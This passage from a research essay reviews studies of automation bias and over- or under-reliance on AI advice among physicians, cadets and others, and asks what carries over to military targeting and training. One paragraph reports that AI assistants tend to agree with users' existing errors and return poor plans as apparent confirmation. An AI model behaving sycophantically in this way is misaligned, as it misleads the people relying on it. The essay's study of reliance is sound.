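Unlike the older tools, language models can give reasons and cite sources, which an expert can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether this helps by having 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical texts, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answers.

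When the physicians reconsidered their answers with AI, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of this gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

When the physicians disagreed with the model, what they did depended heavily on the passages. The next table covers the disagreements in which either the physician or the model was right.

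| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong, physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Physician right in the end | 101 of 144 (70%) | 40 of 75 (53%) |
| Result if physicians had always followed the model | 121 of 144 (84%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |

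Chanda and colleagues stress the danger in the second row. Physicians who had the correct answer usually gave it up when they thought a passage supported a wrong one. They had the domain knowledge to evaluate the passages, and most had practised for years. Source data in a targeting system could mislead officers in the same way.

But the last two rows suggest that the physicians relied on the model too little overall. In these disagreements, they would have been right more often by always accepting its answer, even when no passage seemed to support it. They rejected 92% of the unsupported wrong answers, but also two-thirds of the unsupported right ones. Always following the model would still be a bad policy if its errors were more dangerous than the physicians' own.

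The passages may not have caused the physicians to switch. The physicians judged them after seeing the model's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been more willing to see support for it. The 35% is also imprecise, because only 23 decisions involved a wrong answer with apparent support. The model was Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers. GPT-5 did better on the larger set of questions, answering 93% correctly. A better model makes fewer errors, but physicians may also become less practised at catching them.

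Experts do not necessarily improve on the model they use. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using it did not clearly do better than AI alone.

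A few bad answers can also make professionals in real clinics ignore good ones. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) examined a tool in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Clinicians reported losing confidence in the tool when its advice did not suit the case, and they ignored many recommendations that would have helped. The trained participants in the insect experiment reacted similarly to early errors.

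None of these studies compared domain knowledge with AI knowledge. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng, 2026) did, but its participants played householders, not professionals. The 85 participants used GPT-4o to find five ways to reduce a home's energy use. Jung and colleagues divided them into four groups by whether participants rated their own knowledge of building energy and of AI as high or low.

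The groups differed significantly on only one of 20 measures, the rate at which they identified appliances (p = 0.037), and that difference came from AI knowledge. Jung and colleagues suggest that language models may reduce the differences between people with different expertise. But even if neither kind of knowledge had any effect, 20 independent tests would produce at least one significant difference 64% of the time. With only about 21 people in each group, the study could also have missed real differences on the other 19 measures. The study therefore gives little reason to think that either kind of knowledge matters more.

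*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on pricing used cars, uses more suitable measures. Participants separately rate their familiarity with car prices and with AI. The researchers then record whether each person follows or rejects advice, and whether that advice was correct. The same design could show which kind of knowledge makes professionals more selective if it used trained valuers and replaced the self-ratings with proper tests of knowledge.

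### Trust, wrong advice and accuracy compared

The table sets out what the main studies found for each outcome. A dash means that the study offers no comparison on that outcome.

| Study | Stated trust | Following wrong advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, 265 physicians | Radiologists rated AI advice lower than human advice; others did not | Radiologists about 50%, others about 62% | – |
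| Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists | – | Wrong ratings after wrong suggestions: 80% of inexperienced readers' ratings, 55% of very experienced readers' | – |
| Yu and colleagues, 140 radiologists | – | – | No clear link with experience, specialty, AI experience or skill |
| Nourani and colleagues, 111 people | Higher among novices; experts' trust depended on early errors | – | – |
| Dikmen and Burns, 60 people | Lower with domain knowledge, or little changed | Less with domain knowledge | None, or some, depending on the account |
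| Schaffer and colleagues, 529 people | Higher among people familiar with the game | Familiar people followed less advice of all kinds | – |
| Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians | – | 35% of wrong advice that contradicted a correct answer | 11.8 points for the whole group |
| Jung and colleagues, 85 people | – | – | No clear difference by either kind of knowledge |

People with more domain knowledge tend to follow wrong advice less often, and this is the most consistent finding in the civilian studies. They reported more trust in one study and less in others, and domain knowledge does not clearly predict who becomes more accurate. The Twente result concerns stated trust, the outcome on which the civilian studies disagree most.

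Attitudes still matter. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of the medical research, found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI affected how readily they accepted its recommendations in 10 of 11 studies. Wrong advice reduced their performance in 9 of 10 studies. The effects of expertise were less consistent. Only five studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together, so researchers can rarely trace how one leads to another.

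Experts can also make mistakes by relying too little on AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. As AI improves, dismissing its advice will do more harm and following wrong advice will become rarer, so scepticism that served an expert well with an older system could become a handicap.

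### What carries over to war

Results do not always carry over even from one civilian group to another. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that dermatologists responded quite differently from the non-experts in an earlier experiment, who used AI to sort pictures by art period. Clinics and battlefields differ more than these two settings do. It seems safest to expect that being able to check an AI's answer will help in both clinics and war, because checking depends on seeing the evidence and knowing what it means. How much it helps in war will depend on conditions that most of the medical experiments left out.

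**Feedback.** A doctor may eventually learn from a biopsy or the patient's recovery whether the AI was right. An officer who approves a strike may never find out who was in the building, and one who rejects a strike will learn even less. This lack of feedback makes it hard for officers to judge how reliable a system is. A user would need to know the outcomes of about 70 recommendations to have an 80% chance of noticing that a system is right 80% of the time rather than 90%. A radiologist could collect these from past scans, but an officer might not be able to confirm that many in a whole war.

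The contrast is only partial, because doctors also get late or patchy feedback, and Chanda and colleagues never told their participants which answers were right. Feedback also does not guarantee learning. According to *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. An army that wants its officers to know a system's error rate would do better to measure it in tests and tell them than to rely on their experience.

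Most of these experiments had no time limit, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. An expert who needs several minutes to check a recommendation may do no better than a novice when there are only seconds. But some experts recognise familiar patterns almost at once, and their advantage could grow when nobody has time to reason. It is hard to tell from the medical studies which effect would be stronger, and the answer probably differs between reading a radar screen and reviewing a file on a suspected combatant.

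Unlike a tumour, an enemy will try to change its appearance to fool the software. Suppose an image-recognition system correctly identifies 95% of real vehicles and 30% of decoys. If one object in 20 is a decoy, the system is right 92% of the time. If the enemy then learns what fools it and makes half of the objects decoys, the system's accuracy falls to 63%. A user whose trust matched the old figure would now trust the system far too much, even though they had judged its past performance correctly.

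Both domain knowledge and AI knowledge could help people notice when someone is deceiving an AI system. An officer who knows how the enemy uses decoys may suspect a row of tanks parked in the open, and someone who understands image recognition may know which alterations are likely to fool it. Lending is a closer civilian parallel than radiology because applicants sometimes lie, but neither lending experiment was designed to test whether knowledgeable people are better at noticing such deception.

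**Contested ground truth.** Nourani and colleagues chose a task with definite right answers, and caution that their findings may not hold where errors are hard to define. The right answer can be uncertain in medicine too. Radiologists chose the correct diagnoses for the study by Gaube and colleagues, so experts may have agreed with those answers partly because they had the same training. In war, some questions have a factual answer that nobody can obtain, such as whether a man seen from a drone belonged to an armed group. Others depend partly on judgment, such as whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage.

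Two experienced officers could disagree about such a strike without either being wrong about the facts. If one accepts the system's recommendation and the other rejects it, researchers can't count one decision as automation bias or the other as algorithm aversion. They can still test whether officers notice factual errors in the evidence, such as a wrong address or an outdated photograph. The medical results are most likely to apply to these tests.

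## What training and communication can change

To find out what a course would do, researchers have to train some people, leave similar people untrained, and see which group a faulty system misleads more. Comparing experienced radiologists with novices, or cadets with civilians, can't show this, because those groups differed in many ways besides what they had learned. Researchers have run such training trials with school pupils and online volunteers, but nobody seems to have published one with soldiers.

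### Teaching people about AI

Reading about AI doesn't seem to be enough to prevent over-reliance on it. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year school students to a control group or to a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. According to a summary from the University of Warwick, the text did not significantly reduce this, and it led students to reject more of the correct advice. It apparently made them more suspicious of ChatGPT's answers without helping them recognise the wrong ones.

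A longer lesson worked better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a controlled study of 116 middle-school pupils. Those who attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail were less likely to rely uncritically on a model's answers in a science task. The researchers recommend teaching pupils both facts about AI and how to check its answers, since pupils who can question an explanation elsewhere may not think to question a model's fluent, confident answers. Practice in checking might explain why the workshop succeeded where the text failed, but the pupils were also younger and had a different task. The study measured only short-term effects.

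Neither result shows what happens to trust as an attitude. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model going through its training, while 133 others did a different activity. The first group then rated their own AI literacy a little over half a standard deviation higher. Their average trust in AI fell by 0.43 points, from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's also fell by 0.37, from 4.91 to 4.54, so most of the drop can't be credited to the role-play. The researchers suggest that trust fell in both groups because both activities discussed AI's limitations.

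Knowledge of the task may matter more when people talk to a language model than when they receive fixed advice. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested an AI literacy lesson with a survival exercise in which people ranked items, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The lesson did not significantly affect the accuracy of the final rankings. People who began with better rankings got better advice and finished with better rankings. The more errors people began with, the more errors they tended to get back, because such assistants tend to agree with what the user already thinks. A staff officer who gives an assistant a poor first plan could therefore receive a poor second opinion and take it as confirmation.

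### Physicians with AI training

Physicians who have taken a course on AI still make mistakes when a language model gives them bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

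| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The errors affected only half of the cases. If the physicians did equally well on the other half, they averaged about 62% on the faulty cases by either measure, so the bad advice lowered their scores on those cases by well over 20 points.

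The trial varied the advice but gave everyone the same training, so it shows that physicians with 20 hours of training can still be misled by wrong advice, but not whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Testing that would require a larger trial with both trained and untrained physicians. Suppose untrained physicians follow 40% of wrong advice and trained ones 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 350 pieces of wrong advice in each group. With three per physician, that means almost 120 physicians in each group, or more if some physicians are consistently easier to mislead.

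Because every physician had access to the model, it is also unclear how much of the loss came from being misled and how much from missing out on good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a similar trial in Pakistan, included a group without access. Trained physicians scored 42.6% with conventional resources alone and 71.4% with a language model as well. If the cases in the two trials were about equally hard, physicians who received faulty advice did no worse on those cases than they would have without AI. In the Pakistan trial, physicians with AI scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone, so training had not taught them to make full use of good advice either.

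### Practice with a system's errors

Showing people a system's mistakes before they use it is an alternative to explaining how AI works. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested several versions of this with 418 British adults and an AI that judges whether a mole is cancerous. One group saw no example predictions, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's answer. Everyone then rated their trust in 15 predictions.

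People who saw only examples of confident predictions trusted the AI about as much as people who saw only unconfident ones. Compared with seeing no examples, the warning about altered pictures changed people's ratings of individual predictions and how well those ratings matched the AI's performance. It had no clear effect on a general questionnaire about trust in the system, so an army that used such a questionnaire to evaluate the warning could wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

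Trust ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because they never found out which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues think people responded to how well the AI performed, because the set of cases each person saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration. Much of this may follow from how calibration is calculated. If two people both report 70% trust, and the AI is right in 70% of one person's cases and 50% of the other's, the second person is worse calibrated even if neither noticed how well the AI performed. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

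The study is also one of the few to test both domain knowledge and AI knowledge in the same people. Before the task, participants answered five questions about AI and five about the signs of skin cancer. Neither score significantly predicted their trust, but their general tendency to trust AI did. This result doesn't support the idea that domain knowledge is the better predictor, but it isn't strong evidence against it either. The researchers taught everyone the signs of skin cancer before the task, which must have narrowed the differences in domain knowledge, and the AI quiz was so unreliable that it could have missed a real relationship between AI knowledge and trust.

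Practice with feedback is more promising, though it can backfire. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites research in which feedback about a system's limitations and typical errors helped people avoid relying on it too much or too little, but also research in which people relied on an algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes. Practice probably improves calibration when people learn the conditions under which the system fails, rather than only that it fails. A useful exercise would mix correct and wrong recommendations in realistic proportions and, after each one, show users whether it was right and what caused any error.

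### What West Point teaches

The cadets followed fewer of an AI's wrong recommendations than comparable civilians did, but they had also received more AI teaching than most students. *Embracing the Future* (Grazier, 2025) describes what West Point taught around that time. All cadets took a computing course, usually in their first year, with lessons on AI's strengths and weaknesses and on its social, ethical and military consequences. In spring 2024, instructors replaced the course's programming project with one in which cadets had to use generative AI to create something that neither the cadet nor the AI could have made alone. Third-year cadets outside engineering and computer science learned the basics of building machine learning systems. A philosophy course for all cadets included a laboratory session on the ethics of weapons that use AI to choose targets.

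The effect of this teaching is hard to isolate. Every cadet took the core courses, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and the same cadets were also learning about warfare and decision-making. The cadets in the experiment were nearly 23 on average, which suggests that many had taken the computing course before it included the generative AI project. A course now called AI105, which West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes as compulsory for first-year cadets, starts with the class of 2029. Those cadets arrived after the May 2025 experiment, so it provides no evidence about the new course's effect.

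Researchers could use the change to study the effect of teaching by giving the aircraft task to the classes of 2028 and 2029 at the same point in their studies. Both classes were selected in much the same way, so a clear difference between them would be better evidence about teaching than any comparison with civilians. The comparison would still be between a new course and an older one that also covered AI, and the later class would have had another year of ordinary exposure to chatbots.

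### What to tell users about a tool

Telling people that a system is well tested can make them rely on it more, as it did with the cadets, whether or not that reliance is warranted. Test results improve decisions only if users can apply the results to the case at hand. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a score of 85% on a standard AI benchmark means little to an ordinary user, and recommends simpler summaries of how a model is likely to perform.

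Even a clear performance figure may be too general. For example, a system may do much worse under cloud than its average suggests, and a user who knows this can decide when to follow the system.

Warnings about individual cases improved the performance of physicians who already had AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 such physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating generated by three other language models, with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

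The trial tested both kinds of information together, but the lights probably accounted for most of the effect. A benchmark score is the same for every case, so a physician can't use it to identify which three recommendations are wrong. But the lights may work less well outside the trial. The researchers had inserted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. Several models are more likely to share a real mistake, which could then get a green light.

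Other ways of drawing attention to doubtful cases have changed how much people rely on AI. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people followed correct suggestions more and wrong ones less when they could see how confident the AI was, or when it asked them questions. Detailed explanations of its reasoning made little difference. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to follow wrong answers if the AI expressed uncertainty, although the effect depended on the wording.

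Source data seems more useful than an explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Giving it to Israeli personnel closed the gap in approval between strikes proposed by AI and those proposed by human analysts. This shows that their reliance changed, but not whether their decisions improved. The same review of writing tools describes an experiment in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect answers, whereas links to sources made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Yet most of the dermatology physicians who had the right answer gave it up when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. Sources help when people read them sceptically, but a user in a hurry may notice them without reading them.

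Describing a system as an adviser raised stated trust in the Twente experiment, which did not measure reliance. The higher trust is reasonable if the human can check the advice. But an army could call a system advisory while giving its operators ten seconds per target, and the label would then raise trust because of a check they barely have time to make. Operators would learn more from being told how long they will have, what evidence they will see and how often earlier users correctly overruled the system.

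There is less evidence for giving experts and novices different messages. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants who judged teaching examples with AI help. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%. When it gave only written reasoning, the groups did not differ significantly. The format of advice may therefore affect how much expertise protects people from wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little AI background.

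These results suggest giving experts the evidence and giving novices clear warnings about particular cases, since novices often cannot judge the evidence themselves. None of these studies tested this idea, which would require giving some experts the warnings and some novices the evidence.

### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

Defence officials and companies often say they want to build trust in AI. In *'It's not science fiction'*, Barrett (2026) reports a conference talk by Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons. Hiatt argued that trust in a system is crucial when an operator has only seconds to respond to a mass of drones. His argument is sound if the system works, since hesitation could then lead to deaths, but Epirus also benefits when operators trust its products.

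The effect of more trust depends on whether the system is better than the person using it. Suppose someone is right in a share p of cases without help, the system is right in a share q, and the person follows a share f of the recommendations that contradict their own answer, regardless of whether they are correct. Then

final accuracy = p + f × (q − p)

A person who follows the system's advice gains a right answer when the system is right and they are wrong, and loses one when the system is wrong and they are right. The share of cases of the first kind minus the share of the second is always q − p, however often the person and the system make the same mistakes. The table shows the effect of a trust-building campaign that raises f from 20% to 60% for someone who is right 75% of the time alone.

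| System's accuracy | Final accuracy before the campaign | Final accuracy after the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 84% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 72% | 66% |

With the worst system, the campaign raises reliance but causes six more errors per 100 decisions. Teaching the person to be selective about which advice to follow would work much better. If the person's errors and the system's are independent, and there are only two possible answers, the 60% system will correctly contradict the person in 15 of 100 cases and wrongly in 30. Someone who follows 12 of the correct recommendations and 3 of the wrong ones will get 84 answers right. This matches the result with the 90% system after the campaign, although the person rejects two-thirds of the advice that contradicts their own answer and might well report low trust.

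In experiments reported in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people followed wrong advice most often when their trust was highest and rejected correct advice most often when it was lowest. The researchers therefore tried giving supporting explanations only to people who reported low trust. This makes more sense than encouraging everyone to trust the system, but it would do harm if someone's trust was low because the system was performing badly.

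### Competing recommendations for armed forces

The US Air Force is putting much of its effort into general AI literacy. *DAF Issues New Workforce Plan to Build AI-Ready Force* (Collins, 2026) describes a plan to give all personnel a baseline of AI literacy and to let technical specialists advance without becoming managers. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and supplies the service's equipment, also plans to teach data and AI literacy in every role. The command's implementation plan, dated 1 September 2026, makes training the third of four phases, after a survey of existing skills and AI uses. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) reports a RAND recommendation for certificates that personnel can build up over time.

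The main attraction of a short general course in AI is that it can serve many kinds of users. Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026) describes AI tools that prepare files for promotion boards and recommend sailors' next jobs, so many users will never work with weapons. The Navy's most senior enlisted sailor said that almost anybody can use language models with a little training, and that about 500 sailors had taken an introductory class. A little training may be enough to operate the tools, but the trials with students and physicians give much less reason to think that a short general course will teach people to catch the tools' mistakes.

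Others would put professional competence first. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Reid (2026) wants commanders to draw a "competence line" by deciding which tasks to leave to machines, which to share with them, and which ones soldiers must be able to do without help when a system is wrong or unavailable. Commanders would then train and test soldiers accordingly. Reid also stresses how much faster AI can make an army. The medical evidence supports this emphasis on competence, because doctors with more expertise usually followed wrong advice less often. But expertise takes years to build, and training without the machine does not teach anyone when to accept its correct advice.

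A third approach is to train people with the system they will use. Stassis (2026) reports in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall expects simulations and exercises to be the key to trust between operators and the uncrewed aircraft that will accompany fighters. The Auto-GCAS test pilots similarly trusted their system partly because they had repeatedly watched it work. Instructors can also use simulations to insert failures that a crew might not otherwise see for years, then reveal the right answer.

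In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot argues against training people separately for each type of aircraft, because the new uncrewed aircraft share much of their control software. An autonomous agent may also do something unexpected that turns out to be correct. The pilot wants a common manual that teaches operators to judge such surprises on their merits, estimates risk from how hard a task is for the agent, and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare. The two proposals are compatible if the "system" operators study is the software. Operators could learn its general behaviour once and then practise with each aircraft's own sensors and missions.

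Some researchers think that the organisation needs to change more than the individual. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that armed forces must rethink their headquarters, command structures and careers to reach an "appropriate level of trust". They base this on interviews and existing literature, and did not test whether such changes improve decisions. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* similarly describes organisation and talent as a greater challenge than inventing new technology. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, warns that lessons from civilian work will need substantial adaptation because small units depend on soldiers knowing one another extremely well.

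The strongest reason to change procedures is that well-trained people can still be working under bad rules. Kahn and colleagues note that an army could instruct its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and the resulting mistakes would be the army's fault. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which one procedure, having people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, reduced overreliance. But everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and some still followed wrong advice. Changing the tool can also help, as the traffic lights did for physicians who had already taken an AI course.

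An armed force can combine these approaches, but its training time is limited. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, an international commitment, gives some guidance on how to use that time. It urges states to train everyone who uses such systems or approves their use. These people should "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" (quoted by Kahn and colleagues) so that they can make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The words "those systems" suggest training on particular tools rather than a general course on AI. The clause does not define what counts as sufficient. A government could do so by testing users on a realistic set of correct and faulty recommendations, and letting them use the system in operations only if they accept enough of the correct ones and catch enough of the faulty ones.
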